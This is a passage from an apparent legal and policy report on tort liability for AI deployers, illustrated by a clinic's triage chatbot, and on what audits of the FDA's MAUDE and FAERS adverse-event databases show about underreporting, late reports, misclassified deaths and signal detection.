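At first the managers believe that the chatbot makes one serious error in a million uses. They therefore expect 0.02 errors a year, or one every fifty years, and an average loss of $20,000 a year. The check would prevent half of that loss, so it would save $10,000 but cost $100,000, and the law therefore doesn't require it.

Then the managers find a database that lists 12 serious errors by the same product at other clinics, which used it 3 million times in all. If those clinics reported every error, the rate is four in a million. If they reported only one error in ten, there were 120 errors, and the rate is 40 in a million.

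| What the managers assume | Serious errors per million uses | Errors a year at this clinic | Average loss a year | Saved by the $100,000 check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their original belief | 1 | 0.02 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| 12 reports, every error reported | 4 | 0.08 | $80,000 | $40,000 |
| 12 reports, one error in ten reported | 40 | 0.8 | $800,000 | $400,000 |

Whether the 12 reports make the check legally required depends on what share of their errors the other clinics reported. The check breaks even at 10 errors per million uses, or 30 errors in the 3 million, so the law requires it if the clinics reported fewer than 40% of their errors. If they reported every error, the rate is 4 per million, which is four times what the managers believed, but the check still costs more than it saves. If they reported only one error in ten, the rate is 40 per million, and a clinic that goes without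 the check is careless.

The number of times the clinics used the product (the denominator) matters just as much, because without it the managers could not calculate an error rate. If the 12 errors had come from 1 million uses, the check would save $120,000, and the law would require the check even if the clinics had reported every error.

Other weaknesses in the data matter less here. Allowing for chance, the usual 95% margin of error for a count of 12 runs from about 6 to 21. If clinics reported every error, the saving across that range would be about $21,000 to $70,000, still less than the cost. If half of the 12 reports wrongly blamed the chatbot, but clinics reported only one real error in ten, the check would still save $200,000.

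The managers will rarely know the reporting rate, although researchers have measured it for some medical products. But they don't need to be sure of it. If they think there is more than a one-in-six chance that clinics reported only one error in ten, and assume that clinics otherwise reported every error, the check saves more than $100,000 on average.

It takes less evidence to justify requiring a cheaper precaution. Suppose the clinic could spend $10,000 a year testing the chatbot on less obvious emergencies and fixing the problems it finds, which would prevent a quarter of the serious errors. On the managers' original belief, this would save only $5,000. With 12 reports and full reporting, it would save $20,000, so the clinic would have to do the testing, though the nurse would still be optional.

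### Why a clinic might choose not to look

These managers had read the database, but the law may give them a reason not to. *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) analyses how liability rules affect a party's incentive to find out about a danger before deciding how careful to be.

Suppose the managers have not investigated yet. They think there is a 90% chance that the chatbot makes 4 serious errors per million uses and a 10% chance that it makes 40. The check would save $76,000 a year on average and cost $100,000, so it is reasonable not to have it. For $10,000 a year, somebody could read the reports, question the vendor and find out which rate is right. One time in ten, the clinic would learn that the check would save $400,000, a net gain of $300,000. The information is therefore worth $30,000 a year on average, three times its price, so the clinic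 ought to investigate. The liability rule determines whether the clinic itself gains by doing so.

| Liability rule | Clinic's average yearly cost if it doesn't look | If it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $152,000 | $132,000 |
| Negligence, judged only by actual knowledge | $0 | $20,000 |
| Negligence, with constructive notice | $40,000 | $20,000 |

Under strict liability, the clinic pays for all the harm, regardless of what it knew. It gains from any investigation that costs less than the harm it prevents, so its interests match everyone else's.

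Under a negligence rule based only on actual knowledge, the clinic is better off not investigating. It then pays nothing, because skipping the check is reasonable given what it knows. If it does investigate, it pays for the investigation and, one time in ten, for the check as well.

Constructive notice removes this advantage, because the court also treats the clinic as knowing what it would have found by looking. A clinic that doesn't look has a one-in-ten chance each year of being liable for the $400,000 of harm that the check would have prevented. Its expected liability is therefore $40,000 a year, twice the $20,000 cost of looking.

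The economic case for constructive notice assumes that the clinic can predict what a court will expect. Shavell (2008) notes in *Liability for Accidents* that people may take too little care because they do not know how much care the law requires. No court has told clinics which AI databases to read, so some will probably assume they do not have to read any.

Insurance also complicates the result. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2015) points out that information helps to prevent accidents but also exposes whoever obtains it to classification risk, the risk of being found to belong to a group that pays more for insurance. The paper concludes that the information can have negative value to society. A clinic that expects its insurer to raise the premium after a bad finding has another reason not to look for problems.

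The cost of searching matters too. If a report takes six minutes to read and the reader's time costs $100 an hour, each report costs $10 to read. The information is worth $30,000 to society, so a reasonable clinic wouldn't look for it if that meant reading more than 3,000 reports. Thousands of vague or duplicate entries could therefore weaken the patient's argument that the clinic should have known, even if the crucial report is among them. A good index by product and symptom would strengthen the patient's argument by reducing the number of reports the clinic had to read.

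Too many warnings can be dangerous, even when they are free. Selbst cites work on hospital software that warns doctors about drug interactions. The software has often given so many warnings that doctors ignore them or switch them off, and it logs that they did. A clinic that subscribed to every AI incident alert could likewise have proof of actual notice in its inbox but no staff time to act on it. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, adds that developers can make this worse by sending deployers too many warnings. Herbosch would slightly relax the standard of care in some cases where people oversee an AI system doing repetitive work.

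### Whether liability discourages reporting

So far the clinic has only read other people's reports. If it reports a fault in its own chatbot, it creates evidence that it knew of the fault, and the next injured patient can use it in court. If enough organisations stay silent to avoid this risk, there will be few reports for anyone to read.

McGregor (2026), the founder of the AI Incident Database, believes that fear of liability already discourages companies from sharing incidents. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, he recalls that he always meant companies and governments to collect and share incidents alongside his own organisation. Eight years after he began, they have not done so in the way he hoped. Companies know most about why their systems fail, but a detailed and honest account of a failure is exactly what an injured person's lawyer would want. He mentions a March 2026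 jury verdict against Meta and Google over social media addiction, with about two thousand similar lawsuits waiting on the outcome. Many companies do collect what he calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm".

McGregor thinks governments face a political problem because a catalogue of harms could increase the liability of powerful companies, whereas people broadly accept official catalogues of software vulnerabilities as useful to everyone. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 require reports only of the most serious or safety-critical incidents, and he writes that the infrastructure for handling such data at scale does not exist yet. A bill introduced in Congress that month, H.R. 9333, would define the kinds of incident and create a path to federal reporting.

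McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements, without increasing the company's liability. He advises governments to begin with AI security incidents, label them clearly as such, and broaden the collection later.

This advice is practical but would do little for the clinic. A developer that followed it might repair its own chatbot while every clinic using a rival product learned nothing. A missed emergency is a safety failure and not normally a security incident, so a government that started with security incidents would not record it. Bringing in lawyers would not hide everything either. Privilege generally protects what a company tells its lawyers in confidence, but a patient's lawyer can still ask the engineers what went wrong.

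McGregor draws on long experience but offers no data. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, makes a similar argument about developers, also without measuring the effect. A developer that investigates a danger can use its diligence as a defence, but the records may help an injured person prove that the model caused the injury and that the company knew of the risk, which can lead to punitive damages. Lawyers have seen the same problem in litigation over toxic substances. Ramakrishnan expects it to be worse in AI because regulators can require tests and disclosure from the makers of many other dangerous products.

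The strict liability result in the table assumes that patients can always prove that the chatbot harmed them. If half of them could prove it only with documents from the clinic's own investigation, not investigating would cost the clinic $76,000 a year and investigating would cost $132,000. The clinic would then save money by not investigating, even under strict liability.

None of this proves that liability has reduced reporting. Companies also keep quiet to protect their reputations, and Ramakrishnan thinks that market pressure creates much of the problem independently of the courts. Testing the effect of liability would require comparing reporting before and after a change in liability law, or between similar organisations of which only some can be sued, and neither author does this.

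There is some evidence that lawsuits also reveal information. Ramakrishnan cites a 2016 study that found that private litigators played a direct investigatory role in starting car recalls. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges in its suit against OpenAI that the company compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. In its answer to the suit, OpenAI relies on its testing and its published safety scorecard. A company that expects to be sued therefore has reason to keep some records and to avoid creating others, and nobody has measured which incentive is stronger.

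Even if reporting were mandatory, a company that has not investigated an incident may have nothing to report. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages against a developer that loses a lawsuit over an incident if it neither discovered and disclosed the incident nor took reasonable steps to do so. Another suggestion is extra damages for failing to employ independent investigators. Both would make ignorance more expensive. But Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability alone would be enough, and wants developers to have a legal duty to investigate and outsiders to have the power to check that they do.

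A privilege for incident reports would directly address the fear of lawsuits. It would not protect a company's reputation if the reports named the company, and it could deprive injured people of their best evidence, as a privilege did in the Guillen family's case. But lawmakers can treat the writer and the reader of a report differently. They could stop a patient from using a clinic's report against that clinic, while letting a patient injured at another clinic argue that its managers should have read the report. Clinics would then have less reason to withhold reports and would still have a reason to read those from other clinics.

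### How general the foreseen harm must be

The triage calculation also helps with a disagreement among legal scholars about whether general knowledge of a risk is enough. Everyone can foresee that a medical chatbot will sometimes give dangerous advice, though nobody can predict which patient will get it.

Selbst, writing about users such as doctors, accepts that the harm from an AI error is probably foreseeable under existing doctrine. If a diagnostic tool fails, the injury is the kind people expect from a wrong diagnosis, and the victim is a patient. In practice, though, a doctor often cannot tell when the tool is wrong. If using the tool was reasonable in the first place, courts can hold users liable for every error or for none, and Selbst expects courts to choose none.

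Herbosch, who covers both developers and deployers, takes a middle position. A deployer that relies on an AI system knowingly takes a risk, and a court can ask whether choosing a better system or supervising it more closely would have been worth the cost. The careless act is then the decision to rely on the system, so nobody has to predict the individual error. The triage example supports Herbosch, because the managers can decide whether to hire a nurse without knowing which patient the chatbot will fail. But they need an error rate, which a record of incidents could give them if it came with a denominator and a reporting rate.

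Records could also weaken Selbst's objection by showing which kinds of case a tool gets wrong. A clinic that knows its chatbot handles strokes well but breathlessness badly can take extra care with breathless patients. Selbst hoped that such patterns would emerge, and suggested tax incentives or safe harbours to encourage companies to pool records of their failures in a public repository. Selbst's article also discusses Nicholson Price's proposal to require more validation for riskier medical recommendations. In triage, this would mean that the clinic focuses its testing on advice to stay at home, since wrongly keeping a sick person at home usually does much more damage than sending a healthy person to hospital.

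Herbosch would also demand more care from better-informed deployers. For a simple tool whose limits the developer has explained thoroughly, the standard would come close to strict liability. A public record that informs deployers would therefore raise their standard of care. But if "informed" covers only what a deployer has read, the clinic can again avoid the higher standard by not reading the record. Herbosch's proposal works best if courts also count what the deployer should have found out.

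The other two scholars write about developers. Abungu deals with personal injuries caused by AI agents that work with little or no human oversight, and focuses on duty, which judges decide. In some states, judges deciding duty consider whether the detailed facts made the injury foreseeable, and may dismiss a case before a jury hears it. Abungu argues that judges should treat any personal injury as foreseeable if it results from an agent's misuse, malfunction or misalignment (pursuing something other than what its makers intended). The jury would still consider the details when deciding breach and proximate cause. A record of incidents would therefore add little on duty, but it could help a jury decide whether the developer had tested its agent properly.

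Ramakrishnan argues that developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which most chatbots run, cannot escape liability by calling a model's behaviour impossible to predict. If a substantial risk remains after every available precaution, releasing the model may itself be careless. Lord Reid, a judge in what was then Britain's highest court, similarly said in 1951 that people should not play cricket on a ground if they cannot do so without creating a substantial risk. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer answered a claim about a model's dangerously misaligned behaviour by saying that nobody could have predicted or prevented it. The developers all said they had taken reasonable precautions.

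A record of incidents would help show how large the remaining risk is, and the same reasoning can apply to a deployer. Suppose the chatbot is worth a combined $300,000 a year to the clinic and its patients. If other clinics reported only one error in ten, the chatbot causes $400,000 of harm a year even with the nurse, who costs another $100,000, so the reasonable precaution is to take it off the website. If they reported every error, the chatbot does far more good than harm even without a nurse.

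### Proving that the check would have helped

Even if the clinic was careless not to hire the nurse, the patient has to show that the nurse would probably have prevented the injury. The nurse's check prevents exactly half of serious errors, so the chance that it would have prevented this injury is 50%, and the law normally requires more than that. If courts applied the rule strictly, the clinic could omit a precaution worth four times its cost and never pay damages for doing so.

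Courts have found ways around this problem. Herbosch describes one, the "loss of chance" doctrine, which compensates a patient for a reduced probability of recovery. Courts have applied it mainly in medical malpractice cases. If it applied here, the patient could receive compensation for half of the loss, as the constructive notice figures above assume. A patient harmed by a shop's chatbot would have more trouble relying on the doctrine.

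Ramakrishnan cites a more generous ruling by Judge Guido Calabresi in *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998). If conduct is negligent because it makes a particular kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. Specific incident reports would be especially useful under this rule. If reports had warned that similar chatbots told patients in respiratory failure to wait, and the clinic's chatbot did the same, the patient could argue that the nurse was supposed to prevent exactly this kind of accident.

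The clinic could still argue that its managers would have done nothing even if they had read the reports. Courts face a similar problem when a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, because nobody can be sure that the injured person would have heeded a warning. Many courts let the jury presume that people heed adequate warnings. If courts extended that presumption to public incident reports, the patient would not have to prove what the managers would have done had they read them.

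## Audits of what the FDA's device and drug databases capture

In the triage example, the clinic's duty to hire a nurse depended on how many times other clinics had used the chatbot and what share of its errors they had reported. The clinic's managers knew neither number. Researchers have spent decades trying to measure what share of the harms from medicines gets reported, and more recently they have begun to check reports about medical devices. Their audits are probably the best guide to how much anyone can infer from many public reports of harm, or from a search that finds none.

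### How a report reaches the FDA

Device manufacturers have the main duty to report. The rules below come from the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, and each deadline runs from the day the organisation becomes aware of the event.

| Who reports | What they must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Deaths and serious injuries that its device may have caused or contributed to, and malfunctions likely to cause one if they happened again | FDA | 30 calendar days |
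| Manufacturer | Events that call for urgent action to protect the public, or that the FDA has singled out | FDA | 5 working days |
| Importer | Deaths and serious injuries | FDA and manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Importer | Malfunctions | Manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Hospital or similar facility | Deaths | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital or similar facility | Serious injuries | Manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |

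Hospitals do not have to report malfunctions. For example, a hospital does not have to report that an infusion pump stopped if a nurse noticed in time. A physician's office does not have to report anything, because it is not a "device user facility" under the rules. Doctors and patients can file voluntary reports.

Manufacturers file more than 95% of device reports, although some of these pass on what a hospital told them. They decide which of the complaints they receive are reportable and write the public accounts of what went wrong, even though they have the most to lose from those accounts.

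The drug rules are similar. A company must report a reaction within 15 calendar days if it is serious and missing from the drug's label, and it reports the rest periodically. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily, and some reports come from lawyers. According to *Reported safety events from ultrasound enhancing agents*, the FDA's drug database, FAERS, received almost 22 million reports between 2014 and 2024, and 8.2% of them were of deaths.

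When the FDA publishes a device report, it includes the product's name, the relevant dates, codes for the type of problem, and a description of the event, but removes trade secrets, details that could identify the patient, and the hospital's identification number. In March 2026 the FDA launched a single Adverse Event Monitoring System, which immediately replaced the drug database, FAERS, and was due to replace the device database, MAUDE, by the end of May. *FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS)* (Chen, 2026), a guide for device companies, reported in June that the device data had moved. The audits all used the older databases.

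The duties to report have not changed, but the FDA's databases have become easier to search. *Adverse Events Centralized* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) warns companies that plaintiffs' lawyers may now run their own analyses. Hospitals also have less excuse for not having searched the databases.

### Why the FDA warns against calculating rates

The FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience* warns against using device reports to estimate how often problems occur, compare devices or track trends. Nobody knows how many events go unreported or how often each device is used, and the reports are largely unverified. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* examined 5.1 million reports from 2015 to 2019 and found that the manufacturer had evaluated the device in only 37% of cases.

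In renal denervation, doctors treat stubborn high blood pressure by passing a catheter into the kidney arteries and destroying the nerves around them. The FDA approved two systems for this, Paradise and Symplicity Spyral, in November 2023. Gopannagari, Achuta and colleagues (2026), in *Device and Patient-Related Complications of Renal Denervation for Uncontrolled Hypertension*, found 33 reports in MAUDE up to December 2025, 19 about Paradise and 14 about Symplicity Spyral. They could not find out how many American patients had been treated with either system. Paradise may have more reports because it is more dangerous, because it is used more often, or because its maker reports more conscientiously. Researchers running a clinical trial can calculate a rate because they know how many patients they treated. In three trials of Paradise, 3 of 293 treated patients (1%) had a major adverse event.

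The 33 reports can still justify a precaution if it is easy enough. In four of them, doctors had used a catheter after its expiry date, without any immediate harm to the patient. A hospital doesn't need to know the total number of catheters used to decide that someone should check the date on the packet.

A hospital that wants to know its rate of adverse events usually has to keep its own count. A health system in Georgia logged every adverse event across 37 laboratories involving the contrast agents that doctors inject before some heart scans. Researchers then calculated the number of events per 10,000 injections and compared the trend with FAERS.

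### How many reports are missing

Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that measured how many drug reactions went unreported. The researchers in each study searched intensively for reactions, whether or not anyone had reported them, and then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94% of the reactions were missing from the system, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

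In general practice, doctors reported serious reactions more often than reactions overall, but a median of 80% of serious reactions still went unreported, compared with 95% of all reactions. In hospitals, the median for serious reactions was 95%. In 19 studies that each followed a particular serious reaction to a particular drug, it was 85%.

At the median of 94% unreported, the true number of reactions is about seventeen times the reported one. The range matters more than the median. Each report represents five or six reactions if 82% go unreported and fifty if 98% do, so two people who both accept the review could start from the same reports and reach estimates that differ ninefold.

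This uncertainty would not change whether the clinic should have hired the nurse. She was worth hiring if other clinics had reported fewer than 40% of their errors. If 82% of errors were missing, those clinics would have reported 18%, so the 12 reports would represent about 67 errors, and the nurse would save roughly $220,000 a year at a cost of $100,000. At 94% or 98% missing, she would save far more. However, the patient's lawyer would have to explain why drug-reporting figures that are at least twenty years old should apply to chatbots.

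Underreporting also limits what a hospital can infer from finding no reports about a product. Suppose each serious event has a 6% chance of being reported, independently of the others. After ten events, there is still a 54% chance that none has been reported. The chance of at least one report doesn't reach 95% until there have been 49 events. An empty search result is therefore weak evidence that a product is safe, unless the hospital also knows that the product is widely used and that its users report diligently.

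Even a common, well-documented reaction can generate few reports. Clinical trials have found that the iron infusion ferric carboxymaltose often lowers the amount of phosphate in the blood. Yet *Ferric Carboxymaltose (FCM)–Associated Hypophosphatemia (HPP)* counts only 1,270 reports of the problem in FAERS over the ten years to 2023. Perhaps doctors saw little point in reporting a reaction they already knew about. Such underreporting would not harm anyone who reads the medical literature, but it would mislead a hospital that relied on the database alone.

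For devices, the closest equivalent counts health workers who have reported events, rather than the events themselves. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* (Bhosale, Valipay and colleagues, 2026) combined 19 surveys of doctors, nurses and other health workers. About 45% had come across an adverse event involving a device, but only 17% had ever reported one.

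A nurse who saw twenty failures and reported one counts as someone who reports, so the share of events reported could be much lower than the two figures suggest. The results also varied widely between surveys. Eighteen of the 19 surveys came from India, whose national programme for device reports began only in 2015, and the other came from Saudi Arabia. They are weak evidence of how often American nurses report.

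The surveys are more useful for explaining why people don't report. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023) note in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* that their earlier review linked under-reporting of drug reactions to what health workers knew and thought about reporting. Attitudes are unlikely to have been the obstacle in Bhosale's surveys, where 94% agreed that reporting makes patients safer. But 42% did not know that their country had a reporting programme, and only 19% had attended any training.

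A hospital's reporting system can greatly affect how many device events its staff report. *Establishment of a medical device adverse event management system for hospitals* describes a hospital whose staff reported five events in 2010, one in 2011, and 30 in 2012, after an electronic reporting system came into use at the end of 2011. Most of that increase surely came from better reporting rather than more dangerous equipment, so ranking hospitals by their number of reports would have made this one look worse as its reporting improved.

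### How late the reports arrive

In *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (2025), Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues examined 4,432,548 first reports that 3,028 manufacturers filed between September 2019 and December 2022. For each report, they compared the date the manufacturer said it learned of the event with the date the FDA received the report.

| Time taken to report | Number of reports | Share |
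|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days (on time) | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because a date was missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

Of the reports with usable dates, 600,497 (16%) are known to have missed the deadline, including 1,004 reports of deaths. Reports were late more often for the riskiest class of device (22.4%) than for the least risky (6.9%). BMJ Group's press release, *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, gives a total of over 1.2 million late reports because it counts every report with an unusable date as late.

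Three companies accounted for more than half of all late reports, with Becton Dickinson at 25.2%, Medtronic at 19.5% and Dentsply at 10.1% (Schneider, 2025, *Study: Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*). Everhart and his colleagues could not tell why the reports were late. A company might be hiding bad news or taking time to verify what happened, but the regulations allow neither as a reason to miss the deadline.

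Late reports often arrived in large batches. One glucose monitor accounted for about 42,000 of the late reports in the study, or 7%. Its manufacturer had filed other reports steadily and on time, then filed all the late ones in the month it recalled the device. A hospital that checked MAUDE every month would not have seen these late reports until the recall, which would itself have warned the hospital.

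A late report can still help an injured patient sue the manufacturer. According to the FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, a published report shows when the manufacturer learned of the event and when the FDA received the report. If a company learned of a pump failure in January and reported it in November, a patient injured in June can use the January date to argue that the company had actual notice. The patient could not use the same report to argue that the hospital should have known, because it was not yet public in June.

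### Deaths filed under other headings

Anyone reporting a device event must classify it as a death, an injury, a malfunction or something else. The FDA requires "death" if the patient's cause of death is unknown or if the device may have caused or contributed to the death. Lalani and colleagues (2021), in *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports*, tested how well reporters followed this rule between the end of 1991 and April 2020.

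The researchers used software to find 290,141 reports containing phrases such as "patient expired". Of these, 151,145 were already classified as deaths. They then read a random sample of 1,000 of the others and found that the patient had died in 23% of them. If the sample was representative, about 31,552 reports of deaths were filed under other categories.

The study's two percentages are easy to confuse. The 31,552 reports of deaths filed in other categories and the 151,145 filed as deaths total about 182,700, so 17% were in the wrong category. ICIJ's *Medical device-related deaths being ‘miscategorized’ in key US database, study finds*, from an international network of journalists, mistakenly gives this share as 23%. *Miscategorization of Deaths in the US Food and Drug Administration Adverse Events Database* (Meier, Wang and colleagues, 2019), a smaller and earlier study, found similar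 shares for two heart devices, 17.5% for the Sapien 3 artificial valve and 24.7% for the MitraClip, which repairs a leaking valve.

The FDA objected that a report can mention a death unrelated to the device, especially since many of the disputed reports concerned high-risk devices used in very sick patients. That is a fair point about some of the reports, but it cannot excuse them all, because reporters are supposed to choose "death" even when they do not know why the patient died. Madris Kinard, who co-wrote the study, runs a company that sells software for searching these reports, which gives her both unusual expertise and an interest in showing that the FDA's categories are unreliable.

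Whether a report is categorized as a death, injury or malfunction matters most if the FDA uses the category to decide what to read. Lalani and her colleagues wrote that the agency routinely reviews every report of a death but not every report of an injury or malfunction. An FDA spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency reviews all of them. According to Kinard, the FDA received about 150,000 device reports a month in 2021, up from 65,000 in 2014, so most of those reviews must be brief.

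Because of misclassification, a hospital that searches only for reports classified as deaths will miss about one in six reported deaths. Reading the descriptions would find most of the missed deaths, but it takes much longer, and a court would have to decide whether a reasonable hospital would spend the time. The manufacturer cannot use the time required as an excuse, because it usually wrote the description.

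### Alternative summary reporting

The FDA deliberately created a more serious gap. For about two decades, it allowed some manufacturers to send quarterly spreadsheets instead of an individual report for each event. This arrangement, called alternative summary reporting, was meant to avoid the work of processing thousands of near-identical reports about well-known problems. But the spreadsheets went into an internal FDA database, and the public could search only MAUDE.

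Kaiser Health News, an American news service, revealed the extent of the practice in 2019. It reported that in 2016 MAUDE received 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, while manufacturers sent the FDA nearly 10,000 malfunction reports through the summary programme. The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and released the old spreadsheets, which covered about 5.7 million incidents. They are still easy to miss because the FDA offers them as downloadable files and warns that the MAUDE search page may leave them out.

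A hospital that searched MAUDE carefully in 2016 would have found less than 1% of that year's stapler reports. Comparing brands could have misled it, because a manufacturer with permission to file summaries could look safer than a competitor that reported every event publicly. The hospital could have asked its surgeons and the manufacturer how often staplers jammed or misfired, but it had no particular reason to suspect that the public record was so incomplete.

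The spreadsheets were not "reasonably available or obtainable" for a hospital, which was the test in *Feldman*, so it would be unfair to treat a hospital as knowing their contents. Each manufacturer, however, knew about the events it had reported, so a manufacturer sued at the time could hardly have cited the low number in MAUDE as evidence of what it knew.

Summary reporting continued after 2019. Since August 2018, eligible manufacturers have been able to send quarterly summaries of malfunctions under a newer, public programme, and MAUDE has a field for the number of events each report covers. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm people* (Kenner, 2026) describes a November 2026 BMJ study that found the FDA had also kept allowing summaries through exemptions it never made public.

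Many of those summaries contain hardly any information. In 57%, the manufacturer used a code meaning that nobody had identified a problem with the device or its use, and 38% gave "insufficient information" as the device problem. In 11%, the manufacturer wrongly stated that the report covered a single event, so anyone adding up the events would miss almost 12,000 of them.

A public report that does not describe what went wrong gives weak notice. New York's judges would not let a jury guess the meaning of an unexplained symbol on a pothole map, and a hospital can do little more than guess when an entry identifies no problem. Such entries are also common outside the summaries. In the FDA's counts of device reports from May to September 2026, the code for no identified device or use problem was the fourth most frequent, with 67,215 uses.

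### Duplicates and stimulated reporting

Most of the flaws described so far lead to undercounting, but one event can also appear in the record several times. If a patient dies, the hospital, the manufacturer and the patient's family may each file a report. The manufacturer may then send follow-ups, and if a report involves two devices, MAUDE's search results list each device separately.

Researchers can remove some duplicate reports. *National Analysis of Adverse Events Involving Distal Radius Plate Systems*, a study of metal plates for broken wrists, merged follow-ups with the original report and deleted entries with matching report numbers. This works for copies of the same report but not for separate reports of the same event, which have different numbers. To find those, researchers have to compare dates, ages and descriptions by hand. Gopannagari and colleagues did this for their 33 reports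 and found no definite duplicates, but nobody could compare millions of reports this way.

Stimulated reporting is harder to correct. A news story, an official warning or a lawsuit prompts people to report events they otherwise wouldn't have, some of which may be years old. The number of reports then jumps even if the product is no more dangerous than before. If publicity raises the share of events reported from 6% to 60%, the count rises tenfold.

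Essure, a permanent contraceptive made of small metal coils, shows that both low and high report counts can mislead. Lalani and her colleagues found that 32,000 women complained to the manufacturer about it between 2002 and 2013, but the FDA received only 1,023 reports. Not every complaint is legally reportable, so the difference does not show how often the company broke the rules. Then women organised online, thousands of them sued, and in April 2018 the FDA restricted sales. Zou, Davis and colleagues (2023), in *Safety reporting of Essure medical device*, found 4,994 reports in MAUDE from the first ten months of 2018 alone.

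That is more than sixty times the earlier monthly pace, while sales were falling. A doctor who searched MAUDE in 2012 would have found few reports and might have concluded that Essure caused little trouble, although the manufacturer had already heard from thousands of women. By 2018, the trend might have led a doctor to conclude that the coils had suddenly become far more dangerous, but the number of reports justified neither conclusion.

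A surge of reports makes it hard to claim ignorance. By autumn 2018, no gynaecology department could plausibly say it had never heard of complaints about Essure. But Hand's formula requires an estimate of the next patient's risk, and the surge improves a doctor's estimate much less than its size suggests.

MAUDE gives both the date of each event and the date the FDA received the report, which can help a reader tell whether a sudden increase in reports reflects a new danger or mainly a backlog of old injuries. Reports that predate the first news coverage are often the most worth acting on, especially if several unconnected hospitals describe the same unusual failure.

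## Studies of whether the reports made drugs and devices safer

The FDA has received reports of harm since the 1960s, and despite their gaps, they ought to have prevented some injuries by now. Reports can do this only if someone spots a pattern in them, a regulator or manufacturer acts on it, and doctors change what they do. Researchers have studied the early steps far more than whether fewer patients come to harm as a result. Evidence that reports reveal hazards or lead to new warnings can therefore be mistaken for evidence that they make patients safer.

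The difference could matter in court because an injured patient has to show that a careful defendant would probably have prevented the injury. A hospital that never checked MAUDE could reply that nobody has shown that hospitals that check it have fewer accidents.

### How a pattern of reports becomes a signal

Nobody can read millions of reports, so analysts use software to look for products with an unusually large share of one kind of report. The simplest measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR). Suppose a database holds 1,000 reports about one drug, of which 20 mention liver failure, and 1,000,000 reports about all other drugs, of which 2,000 mention it.

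| | Reports of liver failure | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |
| All other drugs | 2,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.2% |

The ratio is the drug's share divided by the share for all other drugs:

PRR = (20 / 1,000) ÷ (2,000 / 1,000,000) = 10

A ratio of 10 does not show that the drug makes liver failure ten times as likely, because the formula uses only the number of reports, not the number of patients. The 20 reports would give the same ratio whether 10,000 patients took the drug or 10 million.

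The ratio can also change even if the drug is no more or less dangerous. If a television programme prompts 1,000 people to report that the drug gives them headaches, liver failure makes up 20 of 2,000 reports, and the ratio falls to 5. The ratio can be misleadingly high for a drug with hardly any other side effects, because a handful of reports of liver failure will make up a large share of its total.

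Some of the largest ratios come from very few reports. *Real-World Data Mining for Signal Detection of Antipsychotics-Associated Adverse Events*, a Korean study, lists a ratio of 55.68 for memory disturbance, based on two reports. The study did not count this as a signal, but it did count weight gain, which had a ratio of 2.69 based on 77 reports. A common rule requires a ratio of at least 2, at least three reports, and a statistical test of whether chance could explain the result.

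Even a well-supported reporting ratio doesn't show that a drug caused the event. *Signal Detection of Adverse Events Associated with Four Dihydropyridine Calcium Channel Blockers* (2026) found that reports about amlodipine, a common blood pressure drug, mentioned suicide unusually often. The drug might affect mood, but some of the reports may just describe overdoses. The study reports only a potential association.

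If missed breathing problems had a ratio of 10 among reports about the clinic's triage chatbot, the managers would know to test for those first. But they could not multiply their estimated error rate by 10, so they could not use the ratio to decide whether a nurse was worth the money.

### From signals to regulatory action

Regulators often act on safety signals. Dhodapkar and colleagues (*Characterization and corroboration of safety signals*, 2022) followed 603 potential signals that the FDA identified from FAERS and published between 2008 and 2019. By December 2021 the agency had resolved 413 of them, and 322 of those (78%) had led to action. Nearly all of these led to a change in the drug's label, and 59 led to a safety announcement.

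FDA staff had presumably discarded many weaker statistical patterns before announcing these, so the 78% does not show that most such patterns turn out to be real. It also does not show that the FDA was right to act. The researchers searched for published studies on the signals from 2014 and 2015, and found relevant research on 57 that the FDA had resolved. At least one study supported the FDA's decision in only 17 of these cases (30%). Sentinel, the FDA's own programme for checking safety questions in large collections of health data, had published relevant assessments of four signals, and none supported the FDA's action.

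The FDA may still be right despite this lack of support. About 70% of the publications were case reports or small collections of them, which can rarely show whether a drug caused a harm, and the agency may have had evidence it never published. But a patient's lawyer who cites a label change as proof that a drug is dangerous is probably claiming too much.

European regulators have also acted on limited evidence. *Characteristics of drugs safety signals that predict safety related product information update* (Insani, Pacurariu and colleagues, 2018) examined 172 signals that the European Medicines Agency's safety committee assessed between 2012 and 2016. The committee changed the product information in 101 cases and closed the other 71 without action. In 43% of those 101 cases, the only evidence was spontaneous reports, which doctors and patients send in on their own initiative.

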